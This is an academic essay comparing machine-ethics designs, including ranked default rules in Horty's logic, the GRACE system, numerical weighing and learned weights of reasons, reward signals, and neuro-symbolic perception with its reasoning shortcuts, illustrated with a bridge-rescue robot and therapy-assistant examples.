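Baum and colleagues adopt the disjunctive account, but a robot can't work out where to move from a duty to "wait or rescue", so their program picks one proper scenario at random and allows only the primitive actions that fit all the duties in that scenario. Dargasz keeps this rule and justifies it with the example of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it cannot choose.

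Choosing a scenario at random prevents paralysis, and the robot can cite a real reason for what it does in either scenario. But it cannot cite a reason for choosing one scenario over the other, and it may act differently in two identical emergencies. The choice also doesn't depend on how many people are in danger or how likely a rescue is to succeed.

A less visible problem is that the published algorithm makes the draw inside its main loop, so the robot draws again at every time step. Suppose the robot idles whenever it draws "wait", and the people on the map stay where they are. At each step it has an even chance of drawing "rescue" and pushing the person off the bridge. After three steps, the chance that it has done so is seven in eight. Repeated fair draws favour pushing because a robot that has waited can still push at the next step, but a push is irreversible. A designer could prevent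 this by storing the first draw until the situation changes.

Thomason doubts that either account suits an agent that has to plan. Intentions must be specific, so the agent cannot keep only what its alternative plans have in common, which may not form a coherent plan anyway. Some plans are also better than others, so the agent should have reasons for choosing one. A random draw would give it a specific plan but no reason for choosing that plan. GRACE partly meets the need for reasons by leaving the choice to its Decision-Making Module.

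More priorities would reduce the number of ties but cannot remove them all. In GRACE, a rule can contain variables, as in "if patient expresses wish X, follow X", and the Moral Module makes a separate copy for each wish it finds. These copies are not ranked against each other. Written in this form, the rescue rule would produce two copies for two drowning swimmers. If the robot can reach only one swimmer, there are two proper scenarios that no ranking of rules can separate. In Dargasz's simulation, the program that judges the robot settles this outside the logic by treating the duty to rescue as a duty to go first to whoever fell in earliest. The stored rules do not include this moral decision.

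### Reasons that switch off other reasons

In the account so far, a reason loses only to a stronger reason for something incompatible, but a reason can also lose force without being opposed. If a wall looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. If you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, its appearance becomes a much weaker reason to believe this, even though you have no new reason to think it is white or green. Philosophers call this undercutting. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a practical counterpart, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, a soldier who receives an order is supposed to set aside their own view of whether the action is worthwhile.

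Horty represents both in the same way. Each rule gets a name, so other rules can have conclusions about it, such as Out(δ2), which means "rule δ2 is out of play". For a rule to be triggered, it must now also be the case that W and the accepted conclusions do not entail that the rule is out.

Suppose that a lifeboat crew has taken charge of the rescue and wants everyone else to stay away. The swimmer is still drowning, so the premise of δ2 is true, and δ2 still outranks δ1. Add a third rule:

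δ3: crew in charge → Out(δ2)

There are now eight scenarios to test, and only {δ1, δ3} is proper. Since δ2 is excluded, it isn't triggered and can no longer defeat δ1, so the robot has to wait for the person on the bridge. Merely ranking a rule "leave the rescue to the crew" above δ2 would not achieve this, because the new rule would defeat δ2 but δ2 would still defeat δ1, as the reporting rule did in the therapy case. The robot would stay away from the swimmer but still be allowed to knock the person on the bridge into the river.

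Horty's theory can also derive priorities from reasons. For example, a rule might rank δ1 above δ2 if the swimmer is wearing a life jacket. Dargasz describes such variable priorities but builds the robot with a fixed order, as Baum and colleagues did. Neither design includes exclusion, so to get the correct result in the lifeboat case, an engineer has to change the premise of δ2 to "a person is drowning and no crew is in charge". This works, but it requires writing exceptions into the rule one by one, which default rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

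### Whether reasons stay the same across contexts

Jahn and colleagues claim that what counts as a reason typically stays the same across contexts. They write that harm, for example, is a reason against an action in both therapy and transport. A new environment may bring new defeaters, but these extend the stored reason theory without undermining it. If they are right, a system can carry its rules from one job to the next and learn only what is new.

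The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons seems to count against this. He holds that a fact that favours an act in one case may have no bearing on it in another, or may even count against it. That I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but if I find out that you stole it from the library, I may have no reason to do so. If I know that I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy goes on to argue for particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on general principles. If that were right, a stored reason theory would be the wrong thing to build.

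Horty accepts that reasons vary in this way but denies that this leads to particularism. In a default theory, "I borrowed it from you, so return it to you" can be a general rule, and a second general rule excludes it when the book is stolen. The drug case requires both an exclusion and a new rule that leads from "looks red" to "is blue". The variation that Dancy describes can therefore come from a combination of general rules. Particularism has its own difficulty, because if any fact can be a reason in a suitable context, shoelace colour seems to have the same standing as the facts people care about. Some particularists answer that certain facts are reasons by default, unless something interferes. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from other facts are implausible or don't solve the problem.

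GRACE's claim is therefore compatible with holism, because "typically" leaves room for exceptions and Horty's full logic can express them. But the claim is weaker than the example of harm suggests, since harm is among the most stable reasons and the others in the therapy example vary more. The sensitivity of a patient's medical data is normally a reason to keep it private, but that reason no longer applies if the patient asks the system to send the data to a sister. GRACE handles such cases by ranking the patient's wishes above privacy. The system correctly sends the data, but it records that a stronger reason outweighed the patient's privacy, when the patient's consent had removed the privacy reason altogether. The difference matters if the system is also supposed to apologise or make amends whenever it overrides a duty.

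Whether a reason holds across situations also depends on the wording of the fact. "A person is in the water" is a reason to rescue them in the bridge world, where nobody can swim, but not at a public pool. "A person is drowning" is a reason in both places. The second wording makes the rule more stable, but only because whatever detects the fact must now tell drowning from swimming. This moves some of the variation that Dancy describes out of the rules and into perception, where no one can read it.

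How well a reason theory transfers is an empirical question that depends on how many new rules and exclusions each new setting requires. Jahn and colleagues do not report this number. Thomason raises a related difficulty, that nobody has a good account of how to tell an exception to a default rule from evidence that the rule was always wrong. A system has to make this distinction each time it is corrected in a new setting.

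### The cost of checking every set

One simple way to find proper scenarios is to list every subset of the rules and test each one against the definition, which is how Baum and colleagues describe their program. A set of n rules has 2^n subsets, which is 4 for the bridge and about a million for 20 rules. At a million tests per second, 20 rules take about one second, 30 take 18 minutes, 40 take nearly 13 days and 50 take about 36 years. The robot has to reason again whenever the situation changes. Rules with variables also add to the number of rules, since three such rules with ten matches each count as 30.

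The program can skip most of this work for rules like the robot's, whose premises are facts. It can immediately identify which rules are triggered and ignore the rest. If 5 rules in a library of 1,000 are triggered, only 32 subsets remain. Whether a rule is defeated also no longer depends on the scenario, so the program can compare the triggered rules in pairs and discard the defeated ones. The proper scenarios are then the largest sets of remaining rules that the robot can follow together.

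Even those sets are easy to find, because the robot has only six primitive actions. Rules can be followed together if at least one action satisfies all of them. The program can go through the actions, list which of the remaining rules each one satisfies, and keep every list that isn't contained in a longer one. On the bridge without a priority, "south" gives {δ2} and "idle" gives {δ1}, which are the two proper scenarios from the table. Each action gives one list, so there are never more than six proper scenarios, however many rules the robot has learned.

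The shortcut depends on these simplifications. It fails if one rule's conclusion can trigger or exclude another rule, because the set of triggered rules then changes with the scenario. It is also of little use for a language model, which has too many possible outputs to check, and for duties that clash only over a long sequence of actions. In these cases, engineers can translate the theory into a problem for a general-purpose solver. The solver builds up a scenario one rule at a time. When a partial choice of rules leads to a contradiction, it drops every set containing that choice. This often avoids nearly all of the 2^n tests, but no saving is guaranteed in the worst case. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that deciding whether any extension of a propositional default theory contains a given statement is, in general, harder than the already difficult problems that such solvers usually handle,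 assuming that two classes of problems are different, as most computer scientists believe.

Jahn and colleagues list tractability as an advantage of reasons, citing both Horty's logic and defeasible deontic logic, a faster but less expressive alternative. Horty's logic is tractable for simple rules like the robot's, but not in general once rules can trigger and exclude one another, as the lifeboat and stolen book cases require.

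## Weighing reasons when a fixed ranking is too crude

The priority order in Horty's logic records which of two rules outranks the other, but not by how much. Nair and Horty illustrate the problem with a wedding. Max would rather stay away because the date is inconvenient. However, his aunts Olive and Petunia will both be there, and he enjoys their company. Seeing one aunt would not make up for the trip, but seeing both would. As default rules:

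δ1: inconvenient → stay home

δ2: Olive → go

δ3: Petunia → go

Since the inconvenience outweighs either aunt alone, δ2 < δ1 and δ3 < δ1. All three rules are triggered, and δ1 defeats the other two one at a time. The only proper scenario is {δ1}, so Max stays home, which is the wrong answer. With weights of 3 for the inconvenience and 2 for each aunt, the reasons for going total 4, so Max should go. If each aunt had a weight of only 1, they would total 2, and he should stay home. The ranking is the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the ranking can get both right.

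Philosophers call this combining of reasons accrual. A designer can imitate it with a fourth rule, "Olive and Petunia → go", ranked above δ1. GRACE allows such rules because Jahn and colleagues let reasons contain "and" and "or". But ten reasons on the same side have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and someone would have to rank each combination that matters. Nair and Horty also find it implausible that the joint reason is unrelated to its parts.

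Deriving the joint reason from its parts is difficult too. In one medical example, two symptoms each suggest a different disease that drug A treats, but together they suggest a third disease, for which drug A is the wrong treatment. Adding the weights of the two reasons would strengthen the case for drug A, when the combined symptoms should remove it.

A ranking also leaves out probability, because the robot's list of facts either contains "a person is drowning" or doesn't. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a floating shape is a person. If the designer treats that as enough to add the fact to the list, the rescue rule defeats every rule ranked below it, as it would if the robot were certain; otherwise, the robot ignores the risk. Separate rules for "possibly drowning" and "probably drowning" would help, but each needs its own rank, and someone has to justify the cut-off between them.

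### Multiplying importance by probability

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019), written before Baum turned to Horty's logic, proposes a numerical method that handles both problems. Its example is a hospital robot that looks after three patients and sometimes has to recharge. Patients can't signal how urgent a request is, which prevents them from exaggerating to get served first. The task could be fetching water or resuscitating someone, and the robot knows only how likely each is.

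If the robot knew everything, it would use ranked moral principles to rule out the impermissible options, then choose the remaining option that best served its task. Under uncertainty, it instead considers every possible case and every principle that applies in that case. Each pairing of a case and a principle gives a reason whose strength is the probability of the case times the "relevance" of the principle. For each option, the robot adds the strengths of the reasons to the option's expected utility (its average payoff for the robot's task), and it picks the option with the highest total.

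Suppose the battery is too low for the robot to fetch water and still reach the charger. In this example, with invented numbers, a principle with relevance 100 supports answering urgent requests, and one with relevance 10 supports recharging rather than running a trivial errand. Each option's score is the relevance of its principle multiplied by the probability that the principle applies. If the chance of an emergency is 5%, answering scores 5 and charging scores 9.5. At 10%, answering wins by 10 to 9. The robot switches from charging to answering at a probability of one in eleven.

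Designers set the relevance numbers, so nothing in this scheme is learned. The robot stores its arguments as a graph, which lets a reviewer retrace the sum. But the scheme loses firm guarantees. Baum, Hermanns and Speith concede that nobody could verify that the robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is the slightest hope.

Expected utility for the task can also outweigh moral reasons, because both are added into the same total. In one of their examples, an option with moral force 18 and utility 3 beats an option with 10 of each, by 21 to 20. The second option would win if its utility were 12. They defend the single total by arguing that a negligible moral difference shouldn't rule out an option that is far better for the task. Jahn and colleagues later built GRACE to avoid mixing moral force and utility in this way.

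A designer can give a principle infinite relevance, so that it outweighs the others at any probability above zero. But if every request might hide an emergency, the robot would never recharge while a request was waiting. For dangerous systems such as autonomous weapons, the 2019 paper recommends a moral filter that completely overrides the task, even if the system sometimes has to stop because no option remains.

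### Estimating weights from judged cases

Someone still has to assign weights like 100 and 10. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) proposes estimating them from cases in which the right answer is known. Jahn and colleagues mention this system as an alternative to Horty's logic.

Suppose you have promised your mother that you would eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is watching. The promise (weight 2) and your own pleasure (2) favour eating it. Your niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) favour giving it to her, but she stole a toy earlier that day, which counts against rewarding her (3). Eating scores 4 and giving scores 5 − 3 = 2, so you ought to eat the cake.

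Two further facts can change the weights. If your mother releases you from the promise, its weight falls to zero. If your niece sincerely regrets the theft, the weight of the theft falls from 3 to 1. Either fact alone produces a tie, at 2 each or 4 each, which makes both options permissible. If both hold, giving wins 4 to 2. This is the simplest of the paper's four formulas, and the others multiply weights or mix multiplication with addition.

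Alcaraz and colleagues find the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with ten lists of weights and scores each by the number of training cases in which it yields the right set of permissible options. It then keeps the better lists, creates new ones by joining part of one list to part of another, and occasionally changes a number at random. After 100 rounds, it returns the best list.

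The test data were artificial. A program generated a random network of reasons and modifying facts with hidden weights, and used it to compute verdicts for 500 cases with five options each. The search learned from 200 cases and was tested on the other 300. With 50 considerations in the network, it got about 90% of the test cases right, and with 100, more than 80%. Further tests with 50 considerations replaced the answers in up to 40% of the training cases with random ones. The network was also tested with every weight set to 2.5. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

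| Formula | Learned weights | Learned with 40% random answers | All weights equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3 | 90.6 | 62.0 |
| Multiplicative | 92.1 | 92.6 | 69.1 |
| Mixed, first version | 94.7 | 94.7 | 72.6 |
| Mixed, second version | 94.6 | 94.2 | 72.5 |

Much of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which facts count for and against what, and experts would have to supply that knowledge by hand. Learning the weights adds 22 to 28 percentage points. The search is impressively resistant to random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it would still learn a bias that all the human judges shared, such as undervaluing privacy.

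The learned weights are also less informative than they look. A reviewer can see that a promise weighs 2.4, but many sets of weights fit the same verdicts. In Max's case, weights of 3 for each aunt and 5 for the inconvenience give the same answers as weights of 2 and 3. Alcaraz and colleagues report how often the verdicts match, but not how close the learned weights come to the hidden ones. When they trained one formula on data from another, it still got 93% to 96% of the verdicts right, which suggests that accurate verdicts are weak evidence of the exact weights behind them.

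Compared with GenEth, an older system that learned rules from ethicists' judgments, this system can handle inconsistent data but can't produce a general principle. It also treats each fact as simply present or absent, so it handles the accrual of reasons but not risk. Streit has since based a doctoral thesis on the model, using it to answer philosophical objections to weighing reasons and testing the learning agent further.

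### Default rules with numbers

Graff's 2026 Utrecht University dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, stays closer to Horty. In Graff's numeric default logic, a reason is still the premise of a default rule, but every rule and proposition has a number. The numbers make it possible to aggregate reasons. They can also represent higher-order reasons, which affect the force of other reasons, as the lifeboat crew's arrival affected the duty to rescue.

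Putting numbers on propositions lets a system represent degrees. If a designer used these numbers as probabilities and multiplied them by the rules' weights, a 2% chance that someone is drowning would give a rule of weight 100 a force of 2. Neural networks combine inputs and weights in a similar way, and Graff uses this similarity to sketch how a system could learn its rules' weights by gradient descent.

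In a simple version of such learning, the system starts with, say, a weight of 1 for each aunt and 3 for the inconvenience, and a teacher says that Max should go. The system then moves every weight involved towards the right answer by, say, 0.2. The reasons for going now total 2.4 against 2.8 for the inconvenience, and after a second adjustment they outweigh it by 2.8 to 2.6. A genetic algorithm needs only a count of right answers, whereas gradient descent needs a measure of how wrong an answer was. But gradient descent can adjust a great many weights at once.

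People can still read the rule each weight belongs to, but they can no longer easily trace how the weight was set. The lesson about the wedding also made inconvenience count for less in every other decision, and after thousands of such lessons nobody could say which case had produced a given weight. By contrast, a person who adds one priority to a ranking knows exactly which pair of rules it concerns. Graff's dissertation argues that AI systems lack the uncodified skill of seeing what is morally relevant, and that systems that respond well to moral features may be feasible only in limited domains.

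### Reasons that permit and reasons that require

One weight per reason may not be enough. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker in which each reason has two weights. Its justifying weight helps make an option permissible, and its requiring weight helps make the alternatives impermissible.

In Tucker's example, a child is trapped in a burning building. You can save the child and be badly burned, stand and watch, or keep a promise to meet a friend at a café. When you compare saving the child with watching, avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 0. Saving the child's life has a weight of 100 for both. You may stay out of the fire because the justifying weight of avoiding the burns (500) is at least as great as the requiring weight of saving the child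 (100). You may also go in, because nothing requires you to protect yourself. If each reason had only one weight, 500 would outweigh 100, and saving the child would be forbidden.

The promise has a requiring weight of 25, and nothing justifies standing by instead of keeping it. So you may save the child or go to the café, but you may not stand by. A ranking would have trouble capturing this pattern, as would the additive formula for the cake. But the designer has to find two weights for each reason, and in Tucker's theory these can change depending on which alternatives are compared.

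### Weights on facts instead of principles

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) assign weights only to facts, not to moral principles. An argument in their system combines principles and facts to reach a conclusion, and it attacks another argument if it contradicts a principle that the other relies on. The attack gets its weight from the facts.

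Suppose an assistant must protect a patient's privacy and prevent harm. The patient has missed several doses of a medicine. This supports an argument for telling the doctor, which attacks the privacy principle. If the missed doses have weight 3, so does the attack. The user sets a "budget" for how much conflict to tolerate. With a budget of 3, the user may disregard the attack and keep the information private, but a budget of 2 is too small to allow this.

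The system does not learn, and it leaves the final decision to the user. It shows them the possible solutions and the weight of the attacks each one disregards, which suits a doctor with time to think better than a robot on a bridge. The published program also has no accrual. It counts only the largest weight among the disregarded attacks, so two attacks of weight 2 count as 2, a user with a budget of 3 can dismiss both, and Max's aunts would lose again. The general definition also allows adding the weights, which would bring the total to 4 and put it over the budget.

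### Planning when moral theories disagree

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) deals with uncertainty about both outcomes and which moral theory is right. In its main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and can steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next delivery is two hours away, and each hour of waiting carries a 60% chance of death, so he has a 16% chance of surviving if he waits. If he steals the insulin, both live with a 60% chance, only Hal dies with a 15% chance, only Carla dies with a 15% chance, and both die with a 10% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.84 if he waits and 0.5 if he steals. A utilitarian theory therefore favours stealing, but a duty not to steal forbids it.

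The planner uses a procedure called hypothetical retrospection. For each possible outcome, it checks whether the outcome violates any theory when an outcome of another action would not have, and whether the chosen action made such a violation more likely than the other action did. If both are true, there is something to regret. Bad luck alone is not grounds for regret. For example, a company that researches a life-saving drug instead of making a beauty product has nothing to regret if the research fails. The planner looks for the course of action with the lowest probability of regret.

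Stakeholders choose the theories and can rank them or leave them tied. Suppose they tie the two theories in Hal's case and treat two hours of waiting as a single action. Under the basic rule, waiting leads to regret only if Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. Stealing leads to regret in every outcome because it always breaks the duty, so Hal should wait. This holds even if waiting were 99% likely to kill him, since the rule is based on how probable regret is, not how serious the wrong would be. For the rule to favor stealing, the stakeholders would have to rank the utilitarian theory first, so the result would still depend on a ranking.

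The planner calculates a plan from probabilities and theories that people supply, and it learns neither. A reviewer can see which outcomes are objectionable under each theory. The method gives up a common measure of seriousness across theories, but Kolker and colleagues have a reason to distrust such measures. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people believe. The same objection applies to any system that adds up weights.

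### Whether a reward can stand for several reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a reward, the number that makes some actions more attractive than others, cannot replace the weighing of reasons. A reward is not a verdict, because rewards come in degrees and "required" does not. Nor can it be a reason if it has to stand for several different kinds of reason at once. It could measure how good an action is, but only in one respect, and an action can be good in one respect and bad in another. For example, smoking a cigarette is good for immediate pleasure and bad for health, while going for a run is uncomfortable now and good for health.

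They admit that the shortage of numbers is less serious if an action can lead to several outcomes with different rewards, or if each reward counts as a reason for a whole policy. An engineer could add that a reward function may depend on everything in the situation. It could weigh the pleasure against the damage to health and give the agent only the total, and the agent would behave as if it had weighed the reasons itself. But a reward of −2 might come from a health risk partly offset by pleasure, or from a broken promise, and only the broken promise calls for an apology. So although one reward can produce the right action, it cannot represent several reasons.

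A separate reward signal for each value would keep the labels apart. In the ranked version that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed, the agent maximises the first signal and uses the next only to choose among policies that tie on the first. Knoks and Slavkovik object to the fixed order and to counting the agent's own achievement as an ethical value. Achievement can never rank first, but it can rank second, and the agent then puts its own goal ahead of every moral value ranked lower.

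The strict order also brings back the problem of the aunts, since no gain in a lower value can make up for a loss in a higher one. The agent maximises expected rewards, so even a tiny change in probability can decide what it does. If avoiding collisions comes first, cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.09% takes priority over all the deliveries the robot could ever make. Designers can avoid this by using a weighted sum of the signals, but then the agent again maximises a single number.

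Knoks also co-authored the system that learns weights for the cake. That system also adds different kinds of reasons on one scale. Each number stays attached to a named fact, and another fact can cancel it, but a promise and a pleasure still enter the final sum as amounts of the same thing.

### The case for keeping a ranking

Sometimes people don't want reasons to add up. Most would say that no number of on-time deliveries justifies pushing someone into a river. A ranking expresses this directly. If reasons have additive weights instead, with 10 for a push and 3 for a late delivery, four late deliveries outweigh the push, and giving the push a larger weight only raises the number of deliveries required.

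Rankings are also easier to justify than numerical weights. Nair and Horty give examples: a colonel's order overrides a major's, national law typically overrides state law, and a recent court decision has more authority than an old one. An institution supports each of these rankings, but nobody could say whether the colonel's order weighs twice as much as the major's or ten times. A hospital's ethics board can explain why reporting a danger comes before protecting location data, and a patient can dispute that ranking. A patient told that the two weigh 3.7 and 2.9 would struggle to know what to dispute. Changing either number could also alter the outcome when that reason is weighed against any combination of others, including combinations the board never discussed.

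Some reasons may not be comparable. Nair and Horty discuss Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in the Second World War who is torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If each reason has a weight, one must be heavier or the two must be exactly equal. If they were equal, a trivial extra consideration, such as a free train ticket, should settle the matter, but it doesn't. A partial ranking can leave the pair unranked. The system then has to choose in some other way, without treating one reason as heavier or both as equal.

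Designers can combine ranking with weighing. Baum, Hermanns and Speith sort their principles into ranked groups. In one version their framework allows, reasons from a lower group can never outweigh those from a higher one, but reasons within a group still add up. The hospital would then have to defend the order of the groups in public, and would use numbers only to settle conflicts within each group. But if answering emergencies belonged to a higher group than recharging, the robot would go to the patient even when its battery was almost empty and the chance of an emergency was tiny.

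## Turning perception into morally relevant facts

Ranked rules and weighted reasons both need a list of facts to start from. In the bridge problem, Baum and colleagues get this list from a labelling function:

l: S → P(L)

The labelling function l: S → P(L) takes a state s and returns l(s), the set of labels that are true in it. S is the set of possible states, L is a fixed list of labels such as "a person is on the bridge" and "a person is drowning", and P(L) is the set of all subsets of L. At every time step, the algorithm receives both the state and l(s) from the environment. Computing the labels is easy in a grid world because the simulator stores everyone's coordinates, and a short program can check whether a person is on a water tile.

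At a real river, the robot has only a camera frame with a dark shape near the bank. Some component has to work out whether the shape is a person and whether that person is in trouble. Jahn and colleagues write that GRACE infers its facts from observations, but they don't specify how. The obvious tools are a language model for text and a trained classifier for images.

The list L also limits what the rules can respond to. In one of GRACE's therapy cases, the assistant stays idle after a patient announces a plan to self-harm, and the moral advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable harm. The Moral Module adds the rule "if harm X is foreseeable, report it", and the module already recognises foreseeable harm in the next message. Building a detector for foreseeable harm might take thousands of labelled messages, far more work than writing the rule, and the paper doesn't explain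 where the detector comes from.

### From a picture to a probability

The most direct replacement for l is one neural classifier per label, often called a neural predicate. Each classifier takes the camera frame and outputs the probability that its label is true. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, combines such classifiers in a larger model. The first part predicts a list of named concepts, and the second part computes the final answer from those concepts alone. A person can therefore inspect the list, correct a wrong entry and see how the answer changes.

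In many neuro-symbolic systems, written rules replace the second part. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), calls the two parts the concept extractor and the inference layer. In its running example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and the two are independent, the probability that the car must stop is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

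Probabilistic logic generalises this calculation. Let x be the observation, c a complete combination of true and false facts, and y a conclusion. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c from which the rules entail y

Suppose the bridge robot's classifiers give 0.9 for "a person is on the bridge" and 0.6 for "a person is drowning". The detections are independent, the robot can't both wait and rescue, and rescue ranks first. There are four combinations:

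| On the bridge | Drowning | Probability | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | rescue |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | wait |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | rescue |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | none |

The probability is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6 that the duty is to rescue, 0.36 that it is to wait, and 0.04 that neither duty applies. A system that treated every label above 0.5 as true would head for the swimmer and ignore the 36% chance of pushing someone into the river when nobody needs rescuing.

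The sum leaves open whether the robot should follow the most probable duty or require a probability above 0.6 before doing something irreversible. To set that threshold, a designer has to compare the harm of a needless push with the harm of a missed rescue, which brings back the numerical weights that a ranking was supposed to avoid.

The calculation also assumes that the detections are independent. Suppose the camera shows a single person at the edge of the bridge, equally likely to be standing on it or in the water below. Each label gets a probability of 0.5. If the robot multiplies these probabilities, it assigns 0.25 to two people being there and 0.25 to nobody being there, although there is certainly one person.

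With 20 facts, the sum has about a million terms. DeepProbLog, a programming language for such systems, compiles the rules into a circuit that computes shared parts of the sum only once. This often makes the calculation fast, but no method is fast for every set of rules.

The robot design by Wickramarachchi and colleagues records each fact's source and probability. In their screw-fastening example, the camera model estimates the screw's thread size with a confidence of 0.70, while the hole's size comes from the design files and is treated as certain. The planner can then act only on facts that meet a chosen confidence threshold. A therapy assistant could similarly distinguish an age recorded in the patient's file from one guessed from writing style.

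### Rare events

Many morally important facts are rare, so a classifier that does well in tests can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a therapy assistant handles 100,000 messages, and 1 in 1,000 reveals a real danger. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It raises 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so about 4.5% of its alarms are true. The classifier labels about 98% of all messages correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would label 99.9% correctly.

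Since GRACE's example rules rank reporting above privacy, an assistant that counted every alarm as a foreseeable harm would disclose the whereabouts of 21 patients who were in no danger for every one who was in danger. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. A second signal, such as the patient's answer to a follow-up question, would also help. If it were as reliable as the first and independent of it, 69% of the cases flagged by both would be real. Two classifiers that read the same message would not be independent.

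How likely an alarm is to be true also depends on the setting. On a crisis line where 1 message in 20 involves a real danger, 71% of the same classifier's alarms would be true. A designer who moves the system to a new setting has to measure again how far to trust its detectors, even if the reasons stay the same.

### Right verdicts from wrong facts

Labelling every fact in every training picture is expensive, so engineers often train the whole system on final answers alone. They show it a road scene and the correct action, and the training process adjusts the concept extractor until the rules produce that action. This can lead to a reasoning shortcut, in which the network learns the wrong concepts but still gets the right answers.

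In the driving example, the rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that labels pedestrians "red light" and red lights "pedestrian" therefore still chooses the right action throughout training. More data of the same kind can't correct this error, because swapping the labels never changes the action.

The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine installing the network in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. If the network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, the ambulance drives on. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) points out that such errors surface only in later tasks that reuse the concepts. This is a particular problem for reason-based systems, because one of their claimed advantages is that people can revise the rules without retraining the networks.

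Shortcuts can also undermine formal verification. An inspector may prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" label is true, but if the label responds to traffic lights, the proof doesn't show that the car stops for pedestrians.

Whether a task allows shortcuts depends on its rules. If each answer can come from only one combination of facts, a right answer guarantees that the facts are right. Marconato and colleagues compare two rules for a pair of yes-or-no facts, coded as 1 and 0. The rule Y = 2C₁ + C₂ gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so it allows no shortcuts if the training data cover them all. The rule "C₁ or C₂" gives the same answer for three of them. Moral rules resemble the second rule, because ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations but may lead to only a handful of duties.

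In a therapy assistant, for example, a patient's location and diagnosis may both fall under "protect this information". A network trained only on what to protect could mix them up without any visible effect. If the hospital then allowed the assistant to give locations to the emergency services, the assistant might hand over diagnoses.

Feedback in the form of reasons should help, because a moral advisor who says "you should have rescued her, because she was drowning" identifies both the correct action and the relevant fact. But the advisor in Baum and colleagues' design comments only on wrong actions. If a car stops for a pedestrian because it has wrongly detected a red light, its action is still correct, so the advisor does not correct the error.

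### Detecting and reducing shortcuts

Engineers can look for shortcuts before training. The program countrss estimates how many wrong readings of the facts would fit a given set of rules and training cases. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Marconato and colleagues describe a procedure that checks whether the rules allow any shortcut at all. After training, the surest test is to compare the network's concepts with human labels. Without labels, engineers can train several networks and look for disagreement about the facts, which reveals a problem, although networks that agree may still have the wrong concepts.

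Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, measured how much a network's accuracy on actions can differ from its accuracy on facts. They used BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images, with six traffic facts and two possible answers, stop or go. They scored the facts by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a network detects a fact in most of the images where it holds and raises few false alarms. They averaged the results over ten training runs.

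| Training method | Correct actions | F1 for the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods without fact labels | 0.77 | 0.28–0.33 |
| Soft background rules | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Full human labels for the facts | 0.77 | 0.46 |

A further variant left out one term of the training objective. Its F1 fell to 0.11, while its share of correct actions stayed at 0.77. Someone monitoring only the car's decisions could not have told any of these systems apart. Even the network trained with full labels scored only 0.46, so shortcuts can't be the whole problem. The facts were also hard to detect from these images with the small network that Song and Hoehndorf used.

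Their "soft background rules" are statements such as "a red and a green light are never on together". A hard rule would delete every combination of facts that breaks it, so an expert's mistake could exclude what is really in the picture. A soft rule only makes those combinations less probable. It can still mislead the system, which moved towards a shortcut when Song and Hoehndorf deliberately added a rule that favoured it.

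Background rules help only if they separate the concepts that a network could otherwise swap. In another test, networks saw pairs of handwritten digits and learned only from their sum, so they could confuse the left digit with the right one. Nearly all the methods got about 99% of the sums right, but those without the new rules scored at most 0.27 for the digits themselves. The soft rules raised that score to 0.50, and it reached 0.92 when the system also used them to revise the network's first reading. Nearly all the benefit came from one rule about the order of the digits, which held only because the experimenters had built the data that way. Without that rule, the network's own score fell to 0.26.

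A second task can also break a symmetry, but it is easy to choose one that doesn't. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a network trained on two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, can get both right while reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. They suggest also training it on the products, 20 and 6. This rules out that misreading, but a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets every sum and product right, so they are wrong to write that only the correct reading remains. The network would also have to learn which digit in each pair is larger. If experts can miss a symmetry among four digits, designers will probably miss some among dozens of moral rules.

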